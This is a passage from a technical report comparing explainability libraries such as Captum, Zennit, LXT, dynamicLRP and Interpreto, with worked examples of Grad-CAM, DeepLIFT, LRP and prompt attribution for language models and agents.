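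PyTorch also builds a computation graph to compute gradients. The graph records every operation the model performs and how the operations connect. Both ways of writing ReLU leave the same entry in this graph, so software that works from the graph can find steps that hooks miss.

### Grad-CAM needs a grid

A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image. Its output is a stack of grids called channels, and each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the picture. If $A^k_{uv}$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $(u,v)$ and $Z$ is the number of positions, Grad-CAM computes

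$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average effect of channel $k$ on the class score. The heatmap $L$ is the weighted sum of the channels, after a ReLU removes the places that lower the class score. Suppose a layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. The first has a 4 in the top left corner, the second has a 2 in the bottom right corner, and all other values are zero. With weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is 2 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right, so the heatmap shows only the top left.

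OmniXAI requires users to specify the layer with the `target_layer` setting. People usually pick the last convolutional layer, because its channels tend to respond to objects and their parts, while early layers respond to edges and textures. But late layers have coarse grids. In VGG19, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 positions for a 224 × 224 image, so each cell of the heatmap stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels.

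Kokhlikyan and colleagues say that Grad-CAM applies only to convolutional models, but Captum's code also runs on other layers. According to release notes on GitHub, its Grad-CAM is mainly for layers with at least three dimensions (examples, channels and positions), because it averages the gradient over each channel. For a layer with two dimensions, it uses the gradients directly. Alice could therefore run it on a fully connected layer of her diabetes network, but she wouldn't get a heatmap because the layer has no positions.

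Vision transformers can cause a less obvious failure. They split the image into patches, and a layer's output is typically an array of examples × patches × features. Code written for arrays with channels in the second dimension will treat each patch as a channel and average over the features. It then adds the patches together, which destroys the location information the user wanted. Rearranging the array first avoids this, but the user has to know to do it.

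### DeepLIFT replaces the gradient at each nonlinearity

DeepLIFT runs the model on the input and on a baseline, and compares the two runs at every step. For a nonlinear step with input $z$ and output $y$, it replaces the gradient with a multiplier

$$m = \frac{y - y'}{z - z'}$$

where $z'$ and $y'$ are the values from the baseline run. For a linear step the multiplier is simply the weight. DeepLIFT then combines the multipliers the way backpropagation combines gradients, and the attribution is $a_i = m_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$, where $m_i$ is the combined multiplier for feature $i$. This version is called the Rescale rule, and it is the only one Captum has. As Captum's *attribution algorithms* explains, it amounts to modifying the partial derivative at each nonlinearity.

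If a single ReLU has a baseline of −1 and an input of 2, the input rises by 3 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so DeepLIFT's multiplier is 2/3. The attribution is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is the true change in the output. Integrated gradients also gives 2, because the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path from the baseline to the input and 1 for the rest. However, it needs many gradient evaluations, while DeepLIFT needs one backward pass.

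Now suppose the software relies on hooks. If the ReLU is a module, the hook replaces the gradient of 1 with 2/3. If the model calls `F.relu` instead, no hook runs, so the gradient stays at 1 and the attribution is 3. That number doesn't look wrong, so Alice would find the error only by asking for the convergence delta, which would be 1 instead of 0.

The FAQ still warns that DeepLIFT doesn't work properly with functional nonlinearities. But Captum's current source code for DeepLIFT handles many of them. While the model runs, it intercepts certain function calls and substitutes versions with DeepLIFT multipliers:

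- functions of one input, including ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU, exponentials, squares and reciprocal square roots
- multiplication, division, minimum, maximum and matrix multiplication
- softmax, max pooling and taking the maximum along a dimension

Older installations may lack this code. A test with the ReLU above would settle the matter for Alice's version:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F
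from captum.attr import DeepLift

class Tiny(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return F.relu(x)

x = torch.tensor([[2.0]])
baseline = torch.tensor([[-1.0]])
print(DeepLift(Tiny()).attribute(x, baselines=baseline, target=0))
```

A result of 2 means that Captum intercepted the call, and 3 means that it used the plain gradient.

The new code also has to divide credit when an operation combines two changing values. For a product or a minimum, it averages each value's effect when it changes first and when it changes second, which is the Shapley value for two features. The result therefore agrees with integrated gradients on the earlier product example but not on the minimum example.

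### What DeepLIFT in Captum still misses

Any operation outside the list keeps its plain gradient, which is correct for additions, averages and other linear steps but wrong for nonlinear ones. The missing nonlinear operations include logarithms, cubes, PyTorch's built-in layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's values to a standard spread), its fused attention function, and SiLU, the activation function in Llama models. So a transformer can still get a mixture of DeepLIFT multipliers and ordinary gradients. The result also depends on how the developer wrote the model, because the code handles every step of a normalisation layer written out as squares, averages, reciprocal square roots and products.

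Captum also can't reach the sigmoid and tanh steps inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers, such as LSTMs. Its documentation suggests building a custom version of the layer.

Using one module several times causes an error. Captum stores a module's latest input and output on the module itself, so a second call overwrites the values from the first. During the backward pass, the hook uses the stored values for the last call and then deletes them. When PyTorch reaches the earlier call, the values are gone and Captum stops. Many developers define one ReLU and apply it after several layers, as the standard ResNet code in PyTorch's torchvision library does within each block. Creating a separate module for each use fixes the problem. Because Alice sees an error, this failure is less dangerous than the one caused by the functional ReLU.

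The interception code could also treat some of Alice's model weights as patient data. Captum runs the inputs and baselines together as one batch, with the inputs in the top half. To decide whether a matrix multiplication involves two such batches, the code checks that both arrays can have gradients and have the same even number of rows. If Alice explains five patients at once, the batch has ten rows. Suppose her model multiplies it by a trainable 10 × 20 weight matrix using `torch.matmul` instead of a standard linear layer. The weight matrix also has ten rows, so it passes the check. The code would then average the top and bottom halves of the weights as if they came from the patients and the baselines, and the attributions would be wrong. The convergence delta should reveal this error, and explaining four patients at a time would avoid it.

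### LRP needs a rule for every operation

LRP starts with the output score, which it calls relevance, and passes it back through the network. At each neuron it divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* gives the basic version, LRP-0, which in this report's notation is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ji}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ji} + b_j$$

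where $w_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to neuron $j$ and $b_j$ is the neuron's bias.

A neuron with inputs $(1,2)$, weights $(3,-1)$ and no bias receives contributions of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × (−1) = −2, so its output is 1. LRP-0 divides the relevance of 1 into 3/1 × 1 = 3 and −2/1 × 1 = −2. These shares add up to 1, so the step conserves relevance.

Gradient times input also gives $(3,-2)$, because in a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, the $z_j$ in the denominator cancels at every layer and LRP-0 reduces to gradient times input. Anything LRP adds to gradient times input in such a network therefore comes from its other rules.

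LRP-0 also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight were −1.4, the output would be only 0.2. Should the layers above assign this neuron a relevance of 1, its inputs would get 15 and −14. Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, describe two common modifications. The epsilon rule adds a small number $\epsilon$ to $z_j$. The gamma rule replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma w^+$, where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the original neuron, with deliberately large settings, they give:

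| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon rule, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The epsilon rule loses some of the relevance it propagates, so a nonzero convergence delta doesn't always mean a mistake. The choice of rule is another explanation hyperparameter, and users often choose different rules for different layers.

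All of these rules assume fixed weights. Attention layers in transformers multiply two arrays that both depend on the input, so there is no fixed weight to put in the formula. Treating each factor as the other's weight counts the relevance twice, as gradient times input does for $x_1x_2$. Giving each factor half of the relevance restores the total. Softmax and layer normalisation also need their own rules.

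Hook-based LRP software can mishandle additions, even though they are linear. It sends relevance backwards in place of gradients, but a plain `+` has no module to hook. If a model computes 3 + 1 = 4 this way, PyTorch copies the full relevance of 4 to both terms, because the gradient of a sum with respect to each term is 1. The correct shares are 3 and 1. Every ResNet block contains such an addition, so the total relevance could double at each block, growing by a factor of up to 65,536 over the 16 blocks of ResNet-50.

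### Captum's table of rules

According to Captum's *LRP* documentation, each module gets a default rule based on its type, and users can set their own through `module.rule`. Captum's code for the layer version attaches these rules before any propagation. The defaults come from the table `SUPPORTED_LAYERS_WITH_RULES`, and the run stops if a layer that performs computation has neither an entry there nor a custom rule.

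One GitHub user reported that LRP didn't support their video classifier's three-dimensional convolutions, which slide filters over time as well as height and width. Adding the layer type to the table made LRP run, but the user wasn't sure the result was meaningful.

The change was reasonable for the convolutions because a three-dimensional convolution is a weighted sum, like a two-dimensional one, and the same formula applies. It doesn't guarantee that the method handles the rest of the model correctly, since any plain additions would still copy relevance. The table may also have changed since then, so a user with a video model should check the installed version before adding anything.

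Reused modules are also a problem for LRP, which has raised an error for them since version 0.6.0, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the release notes. The same version moved several methods from module hooks to tensor hooks, so that they also work with modules that overwrite their input to save memory.

Users comparing LRP results should also check the scale. According to the documentation, the attributions add up to 1 and users have to multiply them by the output score. The layer version's documentation also gives a total of 1, but its code already does this multiplication, so someone who followed the instructions there would multiply twice.

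### Zennit rewrites the model to suit the rules

Zennit is a PyTorch library that specialises in LRP and similar methods. Its *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* describes the library's three parts. Rules overwrite the gradient of a module. Composites decide which modules get which rules, for example one rule for convolutions and another for fully connected layers. Canonizers restructure the model into a standard form without changing its predictions.

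The built-in rules include epsilon, gamma, ZPlus (which counts only positive contributions) and ZBox (for inputs with fixed limits, such as pixels). They make it easier to vary the rule by layer than in a library with one default rule per layer type.

The neuron with inputs $(1,2)$ and weights $(3,-1)$ shows why canonizers are necessary. Suppose batch normalisation follows it. In a trained model this step just multiplies by one constant and adds another, say −2 and 5, so the final output is −2 × 1 + 5 = 3. With the two steps separate, ZPlus finds that only the first input made a positive contribution to the neuron, and gives it all the credit. Merging them into one step gives

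$$y = -6x_1 + 2x_2 + 5$$

After the merger, only the second input contributes positively. This correctly reflects that the output falls when $x_1$ rises. Both versions make the same predictions, but without the merger ZPlus attributes the output to the wrong input.

Canonizers can also replace a plain addition with a module. Zennit's canonizer for ResNets replaces the `+` in each block with a module called `Sum`, so that a rule can divide the relevance properly.

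A canonizer has to fit the architecture. According to a GitHub issue, Zennit didn't work correctly on DenseNet, an image network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. Several batch normalisation layers connect to several linear layers, so they can't be merged in the usual way. Applying the epsilon rule to the batch normalisation layers gave only slightly better results. Lee and colleagues complain more broadly that users have to work out how to merge, split and modify modules whenever an architecture contains a new pattern. PnPXAI also builds on Zennit, and the LRP implementation in PnPXAI takes a Zennit composite and accepts a traced graph of the model, according to the OpenXAI Project documentation.

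### LXT replaces functions inside transformers

The LXT (LRP eXplains Transformers) library implements AttnLRP, a set of rules for attention, softmax and normalisation, which standard LRP handles badly. LXT's *Drop-in replacements* describes functions that give the same output as the PyTorch originals but compute LRP in the backward pass. To apply the epsilon rule to the example neuron, a developer would replace `torch.nn.functional.linear` with LXT's `linear_epsilon`, call `y.backward(y)` on the output, and read the attributions of about $(3,-2)$ from where PyTorch normally stores the gradient.

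This approach works with functional calls because it replaces the calls themselves. But someone has to edit the model's code, and any nonlinear function they overlook will keep its ordinary gradient without raising an error. When Lee and colleagues wrote their paper, LXT supported Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. Even the change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 required manual adaptation. The user has little to do for a popular model that somebody has already adapted, but a new or unusual one could take a lot of work.

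### dynamicLRP attaches rules to elementary operations

Lee and colleagues' remedy, dynamicLRP, assigns rules to operations in the computation graph instead of to layers. Developers can keep inventing new kinds of layer, but nearly all of them combine the same basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Lee and colleagues wrote rules for 47 of these operations, many of which were easy to handle. Reshaping and similar operations only move numbers around, so the ordinary gradient code already sends relevance to the right place, and activation functions such as ReLU and GELU pass relevance through unchanged.

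The hard part is that the graph doesn't contain every number LRP needs. dynamicLRP divides the relevance of a sum $c = a + b$ as follows:

$$R_a = R_c\,\frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}, \qquad R_b = R_c\,\frac{|b|}{|a|+|b|}$$

PyTorch discards $a$ and $b$ after the addition to save memory, because it doesn't need them for the gradient. dynamicLRP gets them back with what Lee and colleagues call a promise:

1. When it reaches the addition, it postpones the division and continues along the graph towards the input.
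2. It records each operation it passes until it finds one whose output PyTorch kept.
3. It repeats the recorded operations on that output to reconstruct $a$, and does the same for $b$.
4. It divides the relevance and applies the rules of all the operations it passed, so it doesn't have to go back over them.

Skip connections can cause a deadlock between two searches. The first reaches a stored value and has to wait for the second, but the second needs a part of the graph that dynamicLRP can't process until the first continues. The software resolves this by letting a search run ahead of the normal order. It can also save the search paths and reuse them for later inputs.

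Lee and colleagues prove that the running time grows at the same rate as that of an ordinary backward pass. The extra memory grows with the number of promises and the size of the largest stored array. VGG16 needs 32 promises for its 90 operations. RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 transformer layers, needs 243 promises for its 1,465 operations.

In a coverage test, dynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%) in 15 image, text and audio models, with no changes for individual models. Of the 25 missing, one was a weight normalisation step in the speech model Wav2Vec2 and 24 were a variant of the split operation in Mamba-130m, a language model without attention. Mamba-130m has 24 layers, so each layer probably had one gap, which is more serious than it looks from the percentage. The abstract of a February 2026 revision of the paper gives coverage as 99.99%.

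Even when every operation has a rule, attributions can depend on how the developer wrote the model. Lee and colleagues describe the operation-level view as mathematically equivalent to the layer-level view, but their addition rule can give different numbers. Suppose a developer computes the contributions 3 and −2 separately and then adds them. The addition rule divides the relevance of 1 into 0.6 and 0.4. If the same sum happens inside a matrix multiplication, the epsilon rule gives 3 and −2. Both results conserve relevance, but the first doesn't show that one contribution was negative. Canonizers address the same problem in Zennit.

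### How the three remedies performed

Lee and colleagues compared the remedies on two image classifiers. They blurred the most relevant parts of each image first, then repeated the test with the least relevant parts first. A good attribution should make the model's score fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The area between the two score curves measures this difference, and a larger area is better.

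| Model | Method | Area between curves | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | dynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.10 | – | over 12 GB |
| | Gradient times input | −0.003 | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| | Random scores | −0.023 | – | – |
| VGG16 | dynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |
| | Zennit's LRP | 1.69 | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
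| | SmoothGrad | 1.50 | 8.90 | 0.90 GB |
| | Plain gradient | 0.73 | 156.83 | 0.89 GB |
| | Random scores | −0.002 | – | – |

On the vision transformer, both versions of LRP did far better than the gradient methods, which barely beat random scores. The two versions tied, as expected, because Lee and colleagues tuned dynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP. They used a gamma of 130 for convolutions and 0.001 for linear layers, and sent no relevance through the softmax. This is good evidence that dynamicLRP can reproduce specialised rules without edits to the model's code, but the user still has to know which rules suit a transformer.

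dynamicLRP's lead over Zennit on VGG16 is small and depends on how one combines the two halves of the test. When the most relevant pixels were blurred first, SmoothGrad scored 2.87, Zennit 2.72 and dynamicLRP 2.65, with higher scores better. dynamicLRP won overall because blurring the pixels it ranked lowest did the least damage. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which of the two image datasets was used with which model, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the code. In both tests, dynamicLRP used over 60% more memory than the specialised tool it was compared with, probably because it keeps the whole computation graph.

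For text, Lee and colleagues used models that answer a question by marking a span of words in a passage. The word or word fragment with the highest attribution fell inside the model's chosen answer 97.5% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. They cite 94% for LXT, but that figure comes from a different experiment, so the gap is weak evidence about which library is better. The test may also be fairly easy, because these models choose an answer by scoring each position in the passage, and much of each score comes from the word at that position. A method that always picked the start of the chosen answer would get 100% without showing anything about how the model used the question.

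## Explaining language models with these toolkits

The question-answering models in the last test only mark a span of words in a passage, while a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. A token is often only part of a word. Captum and most other toolkits were first designed for classifiers, and that design doesn't suit generated text well.

A classifier has a fixed list of classes, and the user picks one to explain. A language model picks one token at a time from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so a 200-token answer consists of 200 predictions. Attributing each prediction to the tokens of a 500-token prompt gives 100,000 scores, far too many to read.

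The predictions also depend on one another. After "Volkswagen", the word "Beetle" is fairly likely whatever the prompt was. A phrase in the prompt can affect a word directly, or indirectly by changing the words before it.

Single tokens are poor units of explanation. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) uses a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. Replacing only "Palm" probably gives a city that doesn't exist, so the output may change more because the input is strange than because the city matters. Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* points out that the tokenizer can even split "Palm" into "Pal" and "m".

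### Captum's prompt attribution

Captum 0.7 added a wrapper called `LLMAttribution`, which applies feature ablation, LIME and Shapley-value methods to prompts. It works as follows:

1. The user writes the prompt as a template with gaps, and lists the text segment that fills each gap, such as a name or a city.
2. The user gives each segment a baseline, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". Without one, Captum deletes the segment.
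3. The user can group segments, so that the city and the state always change together.
4. The user supplies a response to explain, or Captum has the model generate one. The response then stays fixed.
5. Captum replaces segments with their baselines and measures how the log-probability of the response changes.

For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the log-probability is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

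In step 5, Captum feeds the model the fixed response and records the probability of each token, without generating any new text. Combining these probabilities reduces the whole response to one number that an ordinary attribution method can explain.

Suppose Alice is testing a language model that drafts advice for Bob's patients. The prompt is "The patient is a 58-year-old smoker with a BMI of 34. The main advice is to", and the response is "lose weight". She uses feature ablation on three segments. All the probabilities below are invented:

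| Change to the prompt | P("lose") | P("weight" after "lose") | P(response) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | – |
| "34" becomes "22" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 2.08 + 0.12 = 2.20 |
| "smoker" becomes "non-smoker" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.41 + 0 = −0.41 |
| "58" becomes "30" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0 |

The attribution to "34" is the natural logarithm of 0.36/0.04, so the high BMI made the response nine times as likely. Nearly all of the effect is on the word "lose". "Smoker" has a negative attribution because it makes other advice, such as "stop smoking", more likely.

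Captum can also use plain probabilities, according to its current documentation, *LLM Attribution Classes*. BMI would then get 0.32 and smoking −0.18. BMI's effect is 5.4 times as large as smoking's on the log scale but only 1.8 times as large on the probability scale, so Alice should tell Bob which scale she used.

Alice can't learn from the scores what the model would have written for a patient with a BMI of 22. The scores also explain whatever response she supplies, even if the model would never give it. In Captum's tutorial, for example, Llama 2 completes the prompt about Dave with travel, golf and hiking, but the tutorial then explains a response about playing guitar and wrongly describes it as the model's own output. Letting Captum generate the response avoids this problem, although generation stops after 25 tokens by default.

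### Baselines and interactions in prompts

Deleting a segment often breaks the sentence, so Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that fit the context. When the features are single tokens, the default baseline is token 0. Captum's *Utilities* describes this as a common choice for the unknown-word token, but in GPT-2's vocabulary token 0 is an exclamation mark, so a user who keeps the default will measure the effect of replacing each token with "!".

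A single replacement can also be unrepresentative. The tutorial averages the scores over several trials, with replacements drawn from four pairs of name and pronoun, two cities and five occupations (40 combinations). Miglani and colleagues hoped that future versions would choose segments and baselines automatically, but users still choose them in the tutorials.

Ablating one segment at a time can miss interactions. The tutorial's example is a model that predicts a person plays golf if they are a lawyer or live in Palm Coast. For someone who fits both descriptions, removing either fact alone doesn't change the prediction, so feature ablation gives both a score of zero. Shapley values also account for what happens when both facts are missing, and split the credit equally. With three groups of segments, an exact calculation needs only eight versions of the prompt, so it's often practical for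 a short template.

### What a single score can hide

Miglani and colleagues used sampled Shapley values to explain why a model might say that Dave enjoys golfing, hiking and cooking. The last column below adds up their scores for the three activities:

| Segment | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.466 | −0.264 | −0.452 | −0.250 |
| Palm Coast | 1.081 | −0.876 | −0.270 | −0.065 |
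| FL | 0.607 | −0.362 | −0.351 | −0.106 |
| lawyer | 0.758 | −0.197 | 0.033 | 0.595 |
| His | 0.222 | −0.065 | −0.258 | −0.101 |

The paper describes these as effects on probability, but a score of 1.081 is possible only on the log scale. That score means "Palm Coast" made golfing about 2.9 times as likely. The city also made hiking and cooking less likely, and the three effects sum to nearly zero.

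In Captum, feature ablation and Shapley values can return a score for each response token as well as for the whole response. LIME and KernelSHAP return only a score for the whole response.

Miglani and colleagues note that the words "Dave" and "His" push the model towards golfing over cooking, and suggest that it may have learned a biased association. One prompt is weak evidence of that, but Alice could run the same test on many prompts. Miglani and colleagues also explain why a model labelled a film review "Positive" after seeing four labelled examples. All four had negative scores, and the lowest, −0.275, belonged to the only one labelled "Positive". Assuming the default log scale, the examples together multiplied the probability of "Positive" by about 0.57, but it could still have been the most likely label.

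### Gradient methods for prompts

A second wrapper, `LLMGradientAttribution`, computes attributions at the embedding layer. The tutorial says it supports only integrated gradients, but version 0.8 added two more methods, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the release notes. The wrapper scores individual tokens and doesn't accept templates, so users who want scores for meaningful phrases have to combine the token scores themselves.

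It also leaves out part of the explanation. When the model predicts "weight", the earlier response token "lose" is part of its input and gets its own attribution. Captum's published source code discards that attribution and keeps only the prompt's. The remaining scores therefore may not add up to the change in output, even though integrated gradients has the completeness property. The omitted part is probably small for a two-word response, but it could be large when an answer depends on pages of earlier reasoning.

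### Models that take images and text

Captum can now apply the same procedure to pictures. In a Captum tutorial, Google's Gemma 4 writes a one-sentence caption for a photograph of a Volkswagen Beetle in front of a yellow wall. The user divides the photograph into segments, and Captum's feature ablation covers them one at a time with a plain colour and measures the change in the caption's log-probability. The user can draw a heatmap for the whole caption or for a few words, such as "Volkswagen Beetle".

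The tutorial demonstrates two ways to divide the picture. A grid of four rows and five columns is quick to make, but its cells can cut through the car. SAM-2, a model that finds the outlines of objects, produces 14 segments that are easier to interpret. But if one segment covers the whole car, painting it a single colour leaves a car-shaped silhouette. The model being explained might still recognise the Beetle from that shape, so a low score wouldn't prove that it hadn't used the car.

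The tutorial's text describes compressing the model to 4 bits per weight, but the code loads it at 16 bits. The model's 31 billion weights then take up about 62 gigabytes, so users with a single consumer graphics card will need to add the compression themselves.

### Interpreto

Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) present *Interpreto*, a library for Hugging Face language models, with one module for attributions and one for concepts. They tested it on more than 15 architectures, including BERT, T5, GPT-2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3. The attribution module accepts text classifiers and models that generate text from left to right. The concept module also accepts models that fill in masked words and models with separate encoders and decoders.

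Interpreto's attribution module has four methods that alter the input, including LIME and KernelSHAP, and six that use gradients. Users can get scores by token, word (the default) or sentence, and Interpreto finds the words and sentences automatically. Poché and colleagues' comparison table does not list this feature for Captum, although Captum's templates let users define segments themselves.

Interpreto and Captum also measure different things by default. Interpreto explains logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If a phrase raised the logit of every token by 1, the probabilities would stay the same. Occlusion in Interpreto would give the phrase a score of 1, while feature ablation in Captum would give it 0. Comparisons between the two libraries should therefore use Interpreto's log-probability option.

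The concept module needs no list of concepts from the user, which avoids the main weakness of TCAV. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the model at a chosen layer and records that layer's activations on a dataset.
2. It looks for recurring patterns in the activations, using one of 15 options such as clustering, matrix factorisation or sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent each activation with a few patterns from a large set.
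3. It labels each pattern, either with the words and examples that activate it most or with a description from another language model.
4. It uses gradients to estimate how much each pattern affects the output.

The labels are the weakest part of this process. In one demonstration, Poché and colleagues used 100 news articles to extract 20 concepts from a small Qwen3 model in less than three minutes. The first ten labels include "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". These could be four different patterns with vague descriptions, or one pattern that the method found several times. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that a poor label can come from the model, the extracted patterns or the labelling, and that nobody has a reliable way to tell which.

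Interpreto has two faithfulness metrics for attributions, deletion and insertion, which remove or restore the highest-scoring parts of the input first and track the model's output. Its seven metrics for concepts cover how accurately the concepts reconstruct the activations, how few concepts each input needs, how stable the concepts are, and whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's output.

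### Other recent libraries

IBM's ICX360 can explain a model that returns only text, as many commercial services do. Captum can't, because it needs the probabilities of the response tokens. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) includes a method called MExGen, which changes parts of the prompt, generates new answers with the model and measures how similar they are to the original answer. It scores long passages first, then divides the important ones into smaller pieces, which reduces the number of model calls.

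Another method in ICX360, CELL, searches for a small change to the prompt that leads to a different kind of answer. In the demonstration, the model answers "Airline" when asked for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles. CELL changes "way" to "price", and the answer becomes "$1,099". The search needed only ten model calls, but the new prompt is a different question, so a different answer is expected. Users should check that the altered prompt still tests what they want to know.

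Wei and colleagues' comparison table lists Captum as unable to explain a full generation, but they correctly write in the text that Captum computes the log-probability of the entire response. They also cite a finding that Captum's standard LIME is less effective than MExGen's modified version for the same number of model calls. MExGen's developers produced that result, so an independent test would be useful.

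llmSHAP deals with randomness. Chatbots usually sample their words, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, show that Shapley values then need not add up to the total change. In the calculation, the value of each combination of features appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two should cancel. They may not if the software generates a new answer each time. llmSHAP solves this by storing the first result for each combination and reusing it. That fixes the total, but it also preserves whatever was unusual about the first answer, so a second run could still give different attributions. Captum avoids this source of randomness by keeping the response fixed.

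*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) traces a language model's behaviour to its training data instead of its prompt. It is designed for very large models and datasets, and can save gradients to disk and spread the work over several machines. It also includes the first open-source versions of the methods MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. It would suit a developer who wants to know which training data led to an unwanted behaviour, which prompt attribution can't show.

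### OmniXAI's GPT explainer

OmniXAI's experimental GPT explainer runs SHAP and MACE on a model for tabular data, then prompts ChatGPT to explain the results in plain text, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's introduction. The tool doesn't explain how ChatGPT or any other language model works.

Bob might find this helpful. SHAP would give him ten numbers and MACE an altered patient record, and a paragraph could combine them into something he can read quickly. The paragraph contains no new evidence about the diabetes model, however, and writing it can introduce several kinds of error:

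- ChatGPT could reverse a sign, leave out an important feature or misstate a number.
- It could turn a statement about the model into a medical claim, for example by writing that lowering a measurement will slow the disease when MACE found only that it would change the prediction.
- It could add a plausible reason that isn't in the results. If the diabetes model had wrongly learned that high blood pressure is protective, ChatGPT might invent a medical justification and hide the very fault that Alice was looking for.

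OmniXAI's developers warn that the explainer's text may not be fully accurate, so Alice should keep the original numbers next to it and check every claim against them. Even an accurate summary would repeat any mistakes in the SHAP or MACE results. The explainer also requires an OpenAI key and sends the results to an outside company, which may not be acceptable for patient data.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a more recent tool that gives a language model an attribution heatmap and a rule-based summary of the most influential tokens. The tool also checks the faithfulness of the finished explanation. The summary should reduce misreadings of the heatmap, but it doesn't make the attributions more accurate.

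### OpenXAI, AutoXAI and PnPXAI

As their developers described them in 2022, OpenXAI and AutoXAI handle only tabular data, so they can't explain generated text. PnPXAI works with text models, but explaining a text classifier is much easier than explaining a written answer. To use PnPXAI on a chatbot, Alice would need a way to define text segments and a way to score a fixed response of many tokens. Captum and Interpreto already provide both, so she should check that PnPXAI's current documentation includes them before relying on it.

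### Long reasoning

Many language models now write pages of reasoning before they answer. Suppose the model in Alice's example first writes "A BMI of 34 is in the obese range" and then "lose weight". If she changes the BMI in the prompt to 22 but keeps the whole response fixed, the reasoning still contains "34", so "lose weight" remains likely. The BMI in the prompt therefore gets little credit for "lose weight", though it does get credit for the "34" in the reasoning. Alice could let the model write new reasoning for every altered prompt, but that takes much more computation and brings back the randomness that a fixed response avoids.

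*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) presents a method for measuring these indirect effects in models that take images and text. The method adds up each token's effects on the answer along direct and indirect paths. Suppose, as an invented example, that the BMI has a direct effect of 0.1 on the answer and an effect of 0.8 on the reasoning, and that the reasoning has an effect of 0.9 on the answer. The indirect path contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, for a total of 0.82 before any discount for longer paths.

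*DeltaTrace* (2026) gives each source token a signed score for its effect on the reasoning and the answer together, so users can see which passages counted against the response. On the Qwen3.5-9B model, it outperformed an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure of faithfulness and on 12 by another.

These methods can show that an answer depended on a sentence in the reasoning, but not that the sentence accurately describes how the model reached it. A model could reach an answer early and then generate a justification, and later tokens would still depend on that text.

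### Agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that acts in several steps, for example by searching a database, reading the result and then booking a flight. Each result becomes part of the input to the next step. Removing one document from the record but keeping the later searches it influenced creates a history that could never have happened. The proper test would rerun the agent without the document, but that can be slow, and repeating an action such as a payment could do harm.

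The causes of an agent's behaviour can also be hard to find in a long trajectory. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reports that the evidence for a behaviour often lies far from it and influences it through several intermediate steps. A method that scores only the latest input would miss that evidence.

The right answer also depends on the question. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a tool with a reservation number. Someone who asks why the agent chose that tool needs to see the company policy it followed, while someone who asks where the number came from needs to see an earlier message or search result. An ordinary attribution mixes these sources.

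Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, tested whether attribution could identify what went wrong in failed agent runs, and concluded that it couldn't do so reliably. But they seem to have applied SHAP and LIME to broad categories of behaviour, such as whether the agent used its tools correctly, rather than to the text of the prompt. Such scores can show which problems are generally associated with failure, but they can hardly locate a mistake in a single run, so the result doesn't settle how well prompt attribution would work.

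Their alternative was to have a language model read the record of each run and mark violations from a checklist. Agents lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. This approach found specific faults that a developer could fix, although the judging model can make mistakes. It is also narrower than finding what drove an agent's action, which *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) distinguishes from finding the step where the agent failed. What drove the action matters even when a run succeeds. An agent might approve the right refund because of an irrelevant remark in the customer's message, and a checklist for failures could easily miss that.

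## How explanations are scored, and what the OpenXAI benchmark found

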